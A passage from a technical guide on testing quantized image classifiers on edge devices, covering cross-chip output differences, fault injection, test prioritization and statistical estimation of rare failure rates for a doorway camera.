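| Deployed artifact with its own camera | The whole path from the scene to the answer | Conditions that don't occur during the test |

An emulator is a workstation program that imitates the device's processor. It helps when the team has only a few boards, because many copies can run at once. However, it may not imitate a vendor's accelerator, a separate part of the chip that runs neural networks faster than the main processor.

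Preprocessing needs its own check, because developers often rewrite it for the device. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, compared quantized models on seven classes of hardware. Changing how the images were resized and cropped shifted accuracy by 1.07 points, about nine times as much as quantization did (0.12 points).

Colour conversion can have a similar effect. Suppose a blue coat has red, green and blue values of 30, 30 and 200. The common weighted formula for greyscale (0.299, 0.587 and 0.114) gives a grey value of 49, while a plain average gives 87. The coat would therefore be much lighter or darker than in the training images if the device used a different formula. To find such errors, the tester can save the exact array of numbers that the device passes to the model and compare it with the workstation's, pixel by pixel.

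Stored images also bypass the sensor and the camera's own processing. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites a finding by Cidon and colleagues that differences in this processing can change predictions from one device to another. *WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers* (2026) trained small models on about 30 images per class in five separate runs. Their accuracy could be lower on live camera images than on the validation images, particularly for classes sensitive to small changes in distance, angle or light. Some tests therefore have to use the real camera, even if there is time for only a few dozen scenes.

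### One model file on several chips

The same model can give different answers for the same image on two systems. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) calls this a deployment-induced inconsistency, whether or not either answer is correct. The usual cause is a difference between kernels, the routines that carry out operations such as convolution on a particular chip. A kernel multiplies 8-bit numbers, adds the products in a 32-bit integer and scales the sum back to 8 bits. If one kernel scales the sum to 12.499 and another to 12.501, they store 12 and 13, and later layers can enlarge the difference.

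Shin measured how often this changes the answer by running one INT8 ResNet-50 file on four processors and a graphics chip, with the same 1,000 images and quantization steps.

| Pair | Same integer kernel | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson processor and Raspberry Pi 5 | Yes | 1,000 |
| Older ARM board and Raspberry Pi 5 | No | 965 |
| Older ARM board and Intel PC | No | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and Intel PC | No | 958 |
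| Jetson graphics chip and Jetson processor | No | 961 |

The floating-point version gave the same 1,000 answers on both systems in every pair. Comparing accuracy would hardly have revealed the INT8 disagreements, since the Jetson's graphics chip scored 76.2% and its processor 75.0%. Shin also tried to fix the disagreements by making every quantization step a power of two, which had worked for two kernels on a single graphics chip. Between the Raspberry Pi and the Intel PC, however, this reduced the number of matching answers from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on the rounding.

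*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion. A small INT8 classifier was run on four Raspberry Pi boards with three processor designs, and all 1,000 outputs matched bit for bit across the boards. Two larger INT8 networks also gave identical outputs on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Raspberry Pi 5 for 500 images each, although the timings suggest that the boards used different kernels.

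Integer sums don't depend on the order of addition unless a value overflows or is clipped. Some Intel processors add pairs of products in a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. If the products are 200 × 90 and 210 × 90, the sum is 36,900, so the processor clips it. Which sums it clips depends on how the software pairs the numbers. ARM processors don't have this step.

Clipping may account for some of the disagreements with Shin's Intel PC, but not for the 35 between the two ARM boards. The older of those boards also ran a much older version of the runtime, the software that loads and runs the model. Shin argues that the version made no difference because the floating-point answers matched across all versions. But an update to the integer kernels could change the INT8 answers without changing the floating-point ones, and the pair that agreed perfectly used only the two newer versions.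 Shin also tested only one unit of each device. The two studies suggest that INT8 answers can match exactly across chips, but a tester can't assume they will without checking the particular runtime and model.

Yadav found that the ESP32-S3 microcontroller matched the reference calculations, but the RP2040 microcontroller gave a different class on 2 of 20 photographs with a small network of 61,000 parameters and on 1 of 20 with a larger one. Yadav compared a checksum after every layer and found that all the convolutions matched up to the layer that averages each feature over the whole image, where the first difference appeared.

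That comparison also shows why the final probabilities are poorly suited to detecting differences. With the larger network, 111 of the 120 output values were at a limit of the 8-bit range, where many different scores produce the same output. None of the scores before the conversion to probabilities was at a limit, so the tester should save those scores for comparing devices and calculating margins.

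Yadav scored 430 INT8 models with both the desktop software and the reference calculations to see how much the mismatch between them matters. The average difference in accuracy was only 0.009 points, but individual models got up to 13 more or 8 fewer images right with the desktop software, out of about 300.

Larger surveys show that the same model can give different outputs on different platforms. *Mind the Gap* (2025) ran 87,840 models on hardware from several makers and compared the outputs with those from a baseline platform. The outputs differed for 0.2% of the models on AMD hardware, 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Huawei's Ascend and 14.1% on a Mac. Some differences came from faulty operations, including 13 on the Huawei platform. *MLVC* (2026), which describes a neural video codec, found differences between most combinations of Apple, Intel and Qualcomm devices, runtimes and number formats,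 even with a simple model. Differences in how the software rounds numbers when converting them to and from INT8 may be part of the cause.

### Language models on phones and boards

*Mobile AI Factory* (2026) scored small language models on a server and on a OnePlus 15 phone, and the differences were mostly small. On the phone's main processor, the scores for eight tasks were within 0.0014 of the server's. The largest difference was 0.016, for spam detection, where a few messages near the decision boundary can change the score. The scores don't show how many individual answers changed.

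*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) counted changed labels in two families of text classifier. Changing only the device altered none of 128 labels in either family, though a true rate of 1% could easily have produced no changes in so few comparisons. Quantizing the models on the same graphics chip altered about one label in 192, always where the original margin was among the smallest.

*Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (Michelson, Muric and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results from a desktop computer can be used to choose between models for a drone. The study ran the same 4-bit files of two language models on a Mac and on a Qualcomm board, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The better model on the Mac was also better on the board, but some individual answers differed between the two devices, and these differences recurred in repeated runs. The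 board took roughly 4 to 17 seconds per question, or about two to nine hours per model. Testing on a desktop is a sensible way to narrow down the candidates, but finding failures on particular inputs still requires the board.

### Accelerators that ignore the model's settings

Some faults affect nearly every answer without causing an error message. Shin uploaded a quantized ResNet-50 to Qualcomm's service for testing models on its chips. The model compiled and ran without errors, but the accelerator ignored the quantization steps stored in the file, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The same file reached 75.3% on a PC. Quantizing the model with Qualcomm's own tool restored accuracy to 73.5%. Another vendor, DEEPX, refused to compile a similar file, which is much safer than running it and returning wrong answers.

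A runtime can also move work from the accelerator to the main processor without warning. Developers call this a silent fallback. In Shin's tests, one runtime listed NVIDIA's accelerator software as available but ran the model on the main processor because a library was missing, so each image took 11.83 milliseconds instead of 0.41. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra had a similar problem on a Raspberry Pi and recommend checking the runtime's record of what it used during each run. If they had relied on the settings they requested, they would have compared the main processor with itself and concluded that two sets of kernels agreed.

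A few images are enough to reveal a collapse like the one on the Qualcomm chip. Before any long test, the tester should run about 20 labelled images on the device, compare the scores with those from the workstation, and check that the time per image is plausible.

### Time, storage and transfer

The simplest way to shorten testing is to run fewer settings. TestifAI uses the results from settings with at most two perturbations to predict the rest. For the camera, there are 91 such settings, which need 45,500 queries and take about two and a half hours.

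| Test on 500 images | Queries | Time at 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| All 216 settings | 108,000 | 6 hours |
| Clean, one and two perturbations | 45,500 | 2.5 hours |
| Clean images only | 500 | 1 minute 40 seconds |

Storing all 108,000 of the camera's perturbed images, which are small greyscale files of about 9 KB each, would take about 1 GB. The tester can instead store the 500 originals (4.6 MB), a four-byte random seed for each perturbed image and a short list of settings. These take about 5 MB in total, and the tester can recreate any image exactly from them. They also remain useful when the model changes, unlike the stored errors in Pasandideh and Rettberg's lookup table.

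Sending the images to the board may take longer than processing them. A basic serial connection at 115,200 bits per second carries about 11,500 bytes per second, so each image takes 0.8 seconds to send, four times as long as it takes to process. Sending all 108,000 would take 24 hours. If the device makes the perturbed versions itself, only the originals have to be sent, which takes less than seven minutes.

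The ESP32-S3 board in Yadav's study had 16 MB of flash storage, enough for the originals and a model. The RP2040 board has about 2 MB, so the tester would send one original, run every setting on it, and then send the next.

Only some perturbations are simple enough to run on the device. A change in brightness needs one table of 256 values, which can include the camera's brightness curve. Simulating missing rows takes almost no computation, and a short routine can add noise. If changing a pixel takes ten clock cycles, a processor running at 240 MHz alters the whole image in about 0.4 milliseconds. Fog, rain and lens blur should be applied to the full-size picture, so it is better to prepare them on the workstation. Noise added to the small picture has to be weaker than noise at the sensor.

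To save memory, TensorFlow Lite Micro, a runtime for microcontrollers, may reuse the space that held the input as soon as the first layers have read it. If a program then darkened the contents of that space for the next setting, it would be changing leftover values from inside the network instead of the image, and the model would appear to fail at almost every setting after the first. Yadav's program copied the photograph back before each run, and a tester who perturbs images on the device has to do the same. Comparing the checksums of a few perturbed images with the workstation's would reveal this mistake, along with any difference in the random numbers.

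### Screening on the workstation first

Most of the 108,000 images don't need to go to the device. If both models on the workstation give the same answer by a wide margin, a small rounding difference on the device is unlikely to change it. The tester can therefore screen in two stages:

1. Run the original and integer models on all the images on the workstation. ResNet-50, which is far larger than the camera's model, took Shin's PC about 9 milliseconds per image in floating point and 16 in INT8, so even that would need only about 46 minutes.
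2. Select every flip and every image on which the integer model's margin is below a chosen limit.
3. Run the selected images on the device. If they make up 2% of the total, there are 2,160 of them and they take about 7 minutes.
4. Add a random sample of the other images. A sample of 3,000 takes 10 minutes.

This reduces six hours on the device to about 17 minutes, plus any time needed to transfer images. The selection should also include a few examples of each failure found on the workstation, even when the model was confidently wrong, so that the tester can confirm them on the product itself.

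The evidence for using margins is fairly good. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's small classifier gave a different answer in INT8 than the original model did on 27 of 1,000 images. The original model's average confidence was 0.42 on those images and 0.83 overall, and a limit of 0.5 would have caught all 27. Ahmed and Abbas's converted plant-health model also changed its answers only where the margin was small, although they ran the final file without a physical phone.

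A fixed share of 2% may still be too low. In Shin's tests, about 4% of answers differed between kernels. At that rate, 4,320 of the 108,000 images would be affected, and a selection of 2,160 could contain at most half of them. ResNet-50 chooses between 1,000 classes, so it has more chances of a close result than a model that only decides whether a person is present. The tester can do better by running 1,000 randomly chosen images on both machines, which takes the device just over three minutes, and finding the widest margin at which their answers differ. The tester then sets the limit somewhat above that margin and accepts whatever share of images this selects.

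The same margin limit selects far more images at severe settings than at mild ones, because strong perturbations reduce the margins. If there isn't time to run them all, it makes sense to reserve some of the device's time for each setting. Otherwise, images at the darkest, noisiest settings could take up the whole test.

The random sample catches faults unrelated to margins, such as a kernel that fails on very bright images. If the device and workstation results differ on 0.1% of the images that screening left out, a sample of 3,000 of those images has about a 95% chance of including at least one where they differ. The sample has to be random, not the first 3,000 files. Shin found that using 1,000 images instead of the full set of 50,000 overstated accuracy by an average of 9.8 points.

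### Testing the most suspicious images first

The selected images may still take too long to run, especially on a board that needs 1.8 seconds for each. Test prioritization ranks the inputs so that likely failures come first. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) distinguishes this from selecting a subset, which permanently leaves out inputs that seem unlikely to cause failures. With a ranking, the tester can stop whenever time runs out and resume later from the same point.

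Suppose 1,000 images contain 10 failures and each query takes 0.2 seconds, so the device can test 200 images in 40 seconds. Testing the images in random order finds two failures in that time on average. A ranking that puts eight of the failures in the first 200 images finds all eight.

*Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (2025) describes several ways to rank inputs. The simplest use the model's confidence or uncertainty. Others measure how unusual an input is for the model or how far it lies from the nearest training examples. Some methods slightly alter the input or the model and measure how much the output changes. For the entrance camera, the workstation can calculate all of these measures before the device starts.

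Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* that models are sometimes confidently wrong. Ranking by confidence puts these errors late in the order, while uncertain but correct answers use up the testing time. They propose a ranking based on regular geometric patterns that many classifiers develop late in training. A simpler precaution is to combine several rankings. The tester could take half the images from those with the smallest margins, a quarter from those least like the training data and a quarter at random. This gives a low-sun image that the model confidently classifies as empty a reasonable chance of being tested early.

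The ranking should also spread the tests across different photographs. If one difficult photograph has a small margin at 100 of the 216 settings, its versions could fill the top of the list. Running at most one version of each photograph before any second versions produces more varied failures in the same time.

### When to stop a setting early

If the tester only needs to know whether a setting meets a minimum accuracy, the test can often end early without any loss of certainty. Suppose the camera must classify at least 80% of 500 images correctly, which allows 100 errors. After the 101st error, the setting has failed regardless of the remaining images. If the model is wrong half the time, this happens after about 200 images, so the test takes about 40 seconds instead of 100. Stopping early saves the most time on the settings where the model performs worst, because a setting with few errors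 needs nearly all 500 images.

A different rule ends the test after a fixed number of errors. In *SPINE*, a study of faults in a chip's memory, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) tested each layer of a network until they had 100 wrong answers. Testing is therefore quick where errors are frequent and takes longer where they are rare. If the tests are independent, 100 errors give an estimated error rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value. With 25 errors this rises to about 20%, which is accurate enough to compare settings. At an error rate of 20%, the camera would reach 25 errors after about 125 images.

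Both rules need the images in random order and, like TestifAI's early stopping, neither is suitable for a search for rare failures.

### Errors in the device's memory

The tests so far change the input, but the model's stored weights can change too. Radiation and electrical disturbances can cause a bit flip, which turns a 0 in memory into a 1 or the reverse. Bit flips are unrelated to the flips between an original and a compressed model. The error remains until the device reloads the weights, so a device that runs for months can accumulate several.

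SPINE, published in June 2026, measures how many bit flips a network tolerates. It runs on the real chip and uses a debugger to change the weights of the compiled program in memory, in four steps:

1. Run the program without faults on a set of images and save its answers.
2. Change one randomly chosen bit in the weights of one layer.
3. Run all the images again. If every answer is the same as before, leave the error in place and add another.
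4. If any answer has changed, record the errors, reload the correct weights and start again.

Guimarães and colleagues tested three small networks that classify satellite images into six kinds of land cover. The networks had 840 to 3,744 weights and ran on a Cortex-M3, a basic processor without floating-point hardware. Each network had a version with 8-bit weights and two versions with 4-bit weights. One 4-bit version stored each weight in its own byte, leaving half the bits unused, and the other packed two weights into each byte. Without faults, all the versions had an accuracy of about 98% to 99%.

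The layers nearest the input were the most vulnerable. The packed networks also failed after fewer bit flips than the unpacked ones, because almost every flip hit a bit the network used. Someone who compared only accuracy and memory use would have preferred the packed version, which had the same weights and took half the memory.

However, the unpacked version's advantage is smaller than it looks, because the paper compares the number of bit flips each version tolerates rather than the expected time to failure. The unpacked version occupies twice as many bits, so radiation would cause about twice as many flips in the same time. It would run longer before its first wrong answer only if it tolerated more than twice as many flips.

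Guimarães and colleagues also found that most wrong answers involved the low-order bits of the weights. This is surprising because changing the lowest bit of an 8-bit weight alters its value by 1, while changing the second-highest bit alters it by 64. They say that errors in the highest bit usually crash the program, but don't explain why changing a weight would cause a crash. The method may explain part of the result. If it counts every error present when an answer changes, it includes harmless low-order errors that had accumulated earlier. The findings about layers and packing don't depend on this.

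The full procedure is too slow for the entrance camera. Running 500 images after each bit flip takes 100 seconds. If an answer changes after 10 bit flips on average, collecting 100 such cases takes almost 28 hours for a single layer. With 20 images, it takes just over an hour. Small-margin images are the best choice because their answers are the most likely to change, but they make the network seem more fragile than it is on typical images. The tester can also flip the same bits in the model file on a workstation and use the device only to confirm the worst cases.

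### Low voltage, heat and missed frames

A low supply voltage can also cause bit flips. Guimarães and colleagues mention NeuralFuse, an earlier method for recovering the accuracy a network loses when reduced voltage corrupts its working memory. A battery-powered camera could face this problem as its battery runs down, so it makes sense to run a few small-margin images repeatedly at the device's lowest intended operating voltage. If the answers vary between runs, memory errors are a likely cause. Under normal conditions, Yadav's ESP32-S3 gave the same output every time it processed the same photograph.

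Heat seems more likely to slow a device down than to change its outputs. In Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's tests, a Raspberry Pi 5 reached 88 to 91 °C while running a large network, and the processing time varied but the outputs stayed correct. Michelson and colleagues waited for the graphics chip on their board to cool to 50 °C before each round of timing, which makes different models easier to compare. A camera in a sealed case in the sun won't cool down like that, so the tester should also measure its speed after an hour of continuous use in a warm place.

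Other programs can slow the model even more. *EdgeZSAD* (2026) ran a defect-detection model on an accelerator that another application was also using. Stopping that application reduced the median time per image from 787 to 388 milliseconds and did not change the outputs.

Suppose a camera takes two pictures per second and discards any that arrive while the model is busy. If the model takes 388 milliseconds per picture, it can process every one. If it takes 787 milliseconds, it can process at most 1.27 per second, so it misses at least 36% of them, and a person who crosses the doorway quickly may appear only in the missed pictures. Tests on stored pictures can't reveal this failure, because the model eventually processes them all. To find it, the tester has to play a recording at normal speed, with the device's other software running, and count the pictures that never reach the model.

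## Estimating how often a failure would occur in use

To decide whether a low-sun failure should delay the product, the developer needs to know how many errors it would cause in use. The tests described so far don't measure this directly, because the tester deliberately filled them with difficult images. Suppose half of a test set shows low sun and the camera's model fails on 30% of those images, or 15% of the test set. In use, low sun appears in 0.1% of images, so the same weakness affects 0.03% of all images, a rate 500 times lower.

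*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, makes the same point about robots and drones. Anyone who tests risky situations more often than they occur in use has to correct for the difference before reporting a failure rate.

A search can be very good at finding failures without estimating how often they occur. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two search methods to a commercial truck's driving software. Both found simulated collisions during merging and cut-in manoeuvres where random simulation did not. The method in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) searches for failures that are new and reasonably likely to occur, and also uses the results of all its simulations to estimate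 the overall failure rate.

### The rule of three

The simplest case is a test without any failures. If each image has a probability p of causing a failure and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−np) = 0.05

np = −ln(0.05) = 2.996

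p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a failure, or 100 minutes on the entrance camera at 0.2 seconds per test.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. One failure in 30,000 tests therefore gives a bound of 1.6 in 10,000. The tester can't discard that failure and keep restarting the count until 30,000 images in a row pass, because even a model with a higher failure rate will eventually produce a run of that length without a failure.

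Measuring a small rate takes many more tests than showing that it lies below a limit. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual guideline that estimating a failure probability of 10^(−r) with an error of 10% takes about 10^(r+2) random samples. That many samples contain about 100 failures, as many as Guimarães and colleagues collected for each layer in SPINE. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the camera would have to process a million images, which would take more than two days.

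### Many copies of one photograph

The rule of three requires independent tests, and perturbed copies of the same photograph are not independent. Suppose the tester runs 500 photographs at all 216 settings and finds no failures. Dividing 3 by the 108,000 tests gives an upper bound of 1 in 36,000 on the failure rate. But if the model tends to miss people whose coats match the colour of the door, and none of the 500 photographs shows such a coat, none of the 108,000 copies does either.

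A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent tests the copies are worth:

effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the total number of images, m is the number of copies of each photograph, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two copies of the same photograph. With m = 216, a correlation of only 0.1 makes 108,000 images equivalent to 4,800 independent ones. The equivalent number falls to about 1,000 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 500, the number of photographs, at a correlation of 1. If no image fails, the tester can't estimate the correlation from the results, so it is safest to count each photograph once, which gives a bound of 3/500, or 0.6%.

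Simulated scenes have the same problem. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of driving tests in which 48 scenarios repeated four others, changing only objects that did not affect how the tested car should drive. It also criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes.

Unaltered pictures from one camera can be closely related too. The entrance camera takes 30,000 pictures in about three and a half days. Around 30 of them would show low sun, but those 30 would come from at most four short periods and might show the same few people coming home from work. A test of 30,000 pictures should therefore cover several seasons and entrances as well as different days.

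### Multiplying the failure rate by the frequency

When the tester has measured the failure rate in a rare condition, the number of failures to expect in use is

failures per image = share of images with the condition × failure rate in the condition

Suppose the camera's model fails on 60 of 200 synthetic low-sun images that people have confirmed are valid. The failure rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 37%. If low sun appears in 0.1% of the camera's images, it contributes 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.0003, or 3 failures per 10,000 images. The interval for the failure rate gives a range of 2.4 to 3.7 failures per 10,000 images.

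The share of images with low sun is usually much less certain than the failure rate. If it could be from 0.02% to 0.5%, the estimate runs from 0.6 to 15 failures per 10,000 images, or from one every two days to 13 a day. Running 2,000 synthetic tests instead of 200 would narrow the estimated failure rate to between 28% and 32%, but the combined range would still be 0.6 to 16 failures per 10,000 images, so the developer would learn more by measuring how often low sun occurs.

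How often low sun occurs can largely be calculated. The date, the latitude and the direction of the camera determine when the sun is in view, and weather records show how often the sky is clear at that hour. For a condition like an umbrella, somebody has to go through a random sample of recorded pictures. These frequencies can differ greatly between sites, since a camera that faces north in Europe may never have the low sun in view.

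With several conditions, the tester adds up their contributions. The conditions must not overlap, or some failures count twice:

| Condition | Share of images | Failure rate in tests | Failures per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 0.1% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Rain at dusk, no umbrella | 0.245% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Rain at dusk, with an umbrella | 0.005% | 60% | 0.3 |

The condition with the highest failure rate contributes the fewest failures here because it is so rare. The last two shares are calculated as if dusk, rain and umbrellas occurred independently, but people mostly use umbrellas when it rains. If every umbrella appears in the rain, the three coincide in 5% × 2%, or 0.1%, of images. The last row then contributes 6 failures per 10,000 images, more than any other row. A total like this also leaves out every condition that nobody has thought to test.

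### Importance sampling

Conditions such as light level and camera shake vary continuously, so they don't divide neatly into the rows of a table. Importance sampling applies the same correction to each test separately. The tester draws difficult settings more often than they occur in use, and gives each result a weight that compensates:

estimated rate = [w(x₁) × f(x₁) + … + w(x_N) × f(x_N)] / N

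w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here f(x) is 1 if the model fails on test x and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is the probability of x in use, q(x) is its probability in testing, and N is the number of tests. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) gives a version for testers who know only how common the settings are relative to each other. It divides by the sum of the weights instead of N.

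Suppose 200 of 400 tests show low sun. Each of these has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each of the others has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If 60 low-sun tests fail, they add 60 × 0.002/400 = 0.0003 to the estimate, the same 3 per 10,000 as before. If one of the other tests also fails, it adds about 2/400, or 50 per 10,000. A failure in ordinary conditions counts as much as about 1,000 failures in low sun, so 200 ordinary tests are far too few to measure the overall rate.

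Larger weights make the estimate unstable. Suppose daylight makes up 90% of images in use, but the tester favors difficult scenes so heavily that only one test in 1,000 shows daylight. That test has a weight of 0.9/0.001, or 900. If the model fails on 1% of daylight images, daylight should contribute 0.9 percentage points to the failure rate. But in a run of 1,000 tests with one daylight image, the model will usually handle that image correctly, and daylight will contribute nothing. In about one run in 100, the model will fail on it, which adds 90 points. These contributions average to the correct 0.9 points over many runs, but no single run gives a useful estimate.

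The tester can check for this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 99 tests have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit the weights by drawing only a share α of the tests from the difficult region and the rest from ordinary use. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α is 0.5 and 10 when α is 0.9. They tried this on two simulated control systems. In one, a car had to brake behind another, and the true failure rate was about 0.85%. The gap between their upper bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of tests, compared with 1/sqrt(N) for ordinary random tests. Ten times as many tests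 therefore reduced the gap about tenfold instead of about threefold.

Importance sampling helped only a little for a simulated drone with a failure rate of about 1.37%. After a million runs, it gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling. The difficult region the researchers had identified did not include all the failures.

Their bound is also a poor choice when the tests produce no failures. At 95% confidence, it can't fall below about 8.6/N multiplied by the largest possible weight. With 30,000 tests and α = 0.5, that minimum is 5.7 per 10,000, whereas the rule of three gives a bound of 1 per 10,000.

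Screening on a workstation requires the same kind of weighting. If the device runs every suspicious image but only one in 35 of the others, each failure among the others has to count 35 times.

### Multilevel splitting

For very rare failures, even a well-chosen sampling plan may produce too few examples. Multilevel splitting breaks the small probability into a product of larger ones that are easier to measure. Physicists used the idea in 1951 to study how particles pass through a barrier, and engineers use a closely related method called subset simulation. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) was an early application to neural networks.

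The method needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to a failure. For a photograph of a person, the entrance camera could use the output for "no person" minus the output for "person", which reaches 0 when the model is about to give the wrong answer. The procedure then works as follows:

1. The tester draws, for example, 1,000 random combinations of light, rain and shake as they would occur in use, applies them to the photograph and runs the model on each result.
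2. The program sorts the scores and sets the first level at the score that the top 10% reach.
3. It discards the other 90% and copies the survivors until there are 1,000 versions again.
4. It changes each copy in many small random steps. It rejects any step that takes the score below the level, and tends to reject steps towards settings that are less common in use. This makes the copies different from each other while keeping their mix of settings realistic.
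5. It sets a new level at the top 10% of the new scores and repeats the process until the level reaches 0.
6. It multiplies the shares that passed each level.

If 10% pass each of the first three levels and 40% of the last group fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or 4 per 10,000. The program also produces a varied collection of failing images. If the model never fails, the level may keep rising without reaching 0, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running product of these fractions falls below a chosen limit and report the rate as zero.

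Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties the network should satisfy, 172 could be violated. The method found violations of all 172, while plain random sampling missed the 8 rarest even with 10 billion samples. A typical run took 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes.

Splitting still takes a long time on a slow device. In that experiment, 10,000 versions each took 1,000 small steps at every level, or 10 million queries per level, which would take the entrance camera 23 days. Even 300 versions with 100 steps each would take it 100 minutes per level, and the result applies to a single photograph. The search therefore has to run on a workstation, and the device only confirms the failing images.

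Integer outputs cause another difficulty because the theory behind the method assumes that scores vary continuously, whereas many versions of a photograph can have the same INT8 score. If fewer than a tenth of the versions score above the current level, the next level is no higher and the search stalls. The tester can reduce this problem by scoring with simulated quantization in floating point and then checking the failures with the integer model.

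### Splitting on a digit classifier and on language models

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared two forms of subset simulation on a classifier of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, they used a million random perturbations to establish the true rate of wrong answers, which averaged 0.403%. SCARCE replaces the usual score with a measure of how close an image's internal features are to those of known failures.

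| Method | Estimated failure rate | Average error | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard subset simulation | 0.964% | 0.572 points | 447,160 |
| SCARCE, five versions | 0.402% to 0.403% | About 0.001 points | 660,820 to 714,960 |

The standard method overestimated the rate by a factor of 2.4. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loosely set threshold, which made the method count images as failures too early. The result doesn't show that splitting itself overestimates failure rates. This particular error can't occur if the last level is the point at which the model's answer changes, as in the procedure above.

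SCARCE's reported accuracy also calls for some caution. If the failures were spread evenly over the 100 images, the reference rate for each image would have a typical error of about 0.005 points, several times larger than the error reported for SCARCE. The reported error may be smaller because the failures are concentrated in a few images, or because the two estimates are not independent, since the random perturbations also supplied the dataset. At a rate of 0.4%, about 25,000 random perturbations would measure the average to within 10%, so the experiment tests SCARCE's accuracy but not the savings that would justify splitting for much rarer failures.

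In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated the probability that a small language model would choose a particular token when that probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched through possible input texts often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, which would be easy to mistake for evidence of safety. Parulekar and Liu instead applied splitting to the model's internal values. Their method was often more accurate than the best existing one, but it samples from a fitted approximation of those values, so a poor fit biases the result. The existing method tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities. Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimating can be preferable in a safety audit, where missing a real risk is worse than raising a false alarm.

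Importance sampling and splitting can both miss a whole group of failures. Helal and Elvira warn that a search may settle on one failure region and neglect others. A search that finds failures in low sun might never reach the separate group in rain at dusk, and the estimate would be too low with no sign of the error. Repeating the search from different starting images and checking whether the estimates agree reduces this risk.

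Estimation is also harder when many settings vary. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of tests for self-driving cars, practitioners already use subset simulation but consider scenarios with many variables a major limitation. Webb and colleagues likewise needed more steps for small colour photographs than for images of digits, which have about a quarter as many input values. For the entrance camera, varying a few physical settings, such as light, rain and shake, is better than varying thousands of pixels.

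### Correcting synthetic results with real photographs

All these estimates inherit any bias in the synthetic images. A small set of labelled real photographs can correct for it through prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method combines a large set of cheap predictions with a small set of reliable measurements. Here, the synthetic test serves as a prediction of whether the camera's model would fail on the real scene:

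corrected rate = synthetic failure rate in the large set + (real failure rate − synthetic failure rate) in the small set

For the small set, the tester photographs real low-sun scenes and makes a synthetic version of each. Both sets must cover the same mix of scenes. Suppose the model fails on 30% of 2,000 synthetic images. In 100 matched scenes, it fails on both versions in 20 scenes, only the real version in 2 and only the synthetic version in 8. The failure rate is therefore 22% on the real images and 28% on the synthetic ones, a difference of 6 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from 30% gives a corrected rate of 24%.

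The standard error of the corrected rate is about 3.3 points. The 100 real photographs alone would give an estimate of 22% with a standard error of 4.1 points, and matching the corrected estimate's precision would take about 160 real photographs. The gain depends on how often the results on the synthetic and real versions agree. If they were unrelated, the standard error would rise to about 6.2 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the synthetic images.

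The correction fails if the real sample contains no examples of the rare condition. If the tester labels 500 independent, ordinary pictures from the camera, there is a 61% chance that none shows low sun. The formula still produces a correction, but it measures how well synthetic daylight matches real daylight. The interval may be narrow, because the model rarely fails on either real or synthetic daylight pictures.

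The real photographs therefore have to be taken in low sun. The tester uses them to correct the failure rate in low sun, then multiplies that rate by the share of images with low sun, which is still as uncertain as before. With a rate of 24% and a share between 0.02% and 0.5%, the estimate runs from about 0.5 to 12 failures per 10,000 images. Low sun lasts only a minute or two a day at the entrance, so one camera needs at least three months to collect 100 scenes from different days. Eight cameras at different entrances would need about two weeks if the sky stays clear.

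## Repairing the model and testing it again

Suppose low sun causes enough errors at the building entrance to justify a repair. These errors could have several causes. The training photographs may have contained no low sun, or the network may be too small to learn the condition. The quantization ranges may be wrong for such bright images, or the device may prepare its images differently from the training code. Adding low-sun photographs to the training data fixes only the first cause, so the developer should find the cause before choosing a repair.

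### Checks that separate the causes

The cheapest checks come first in this table:

| Cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
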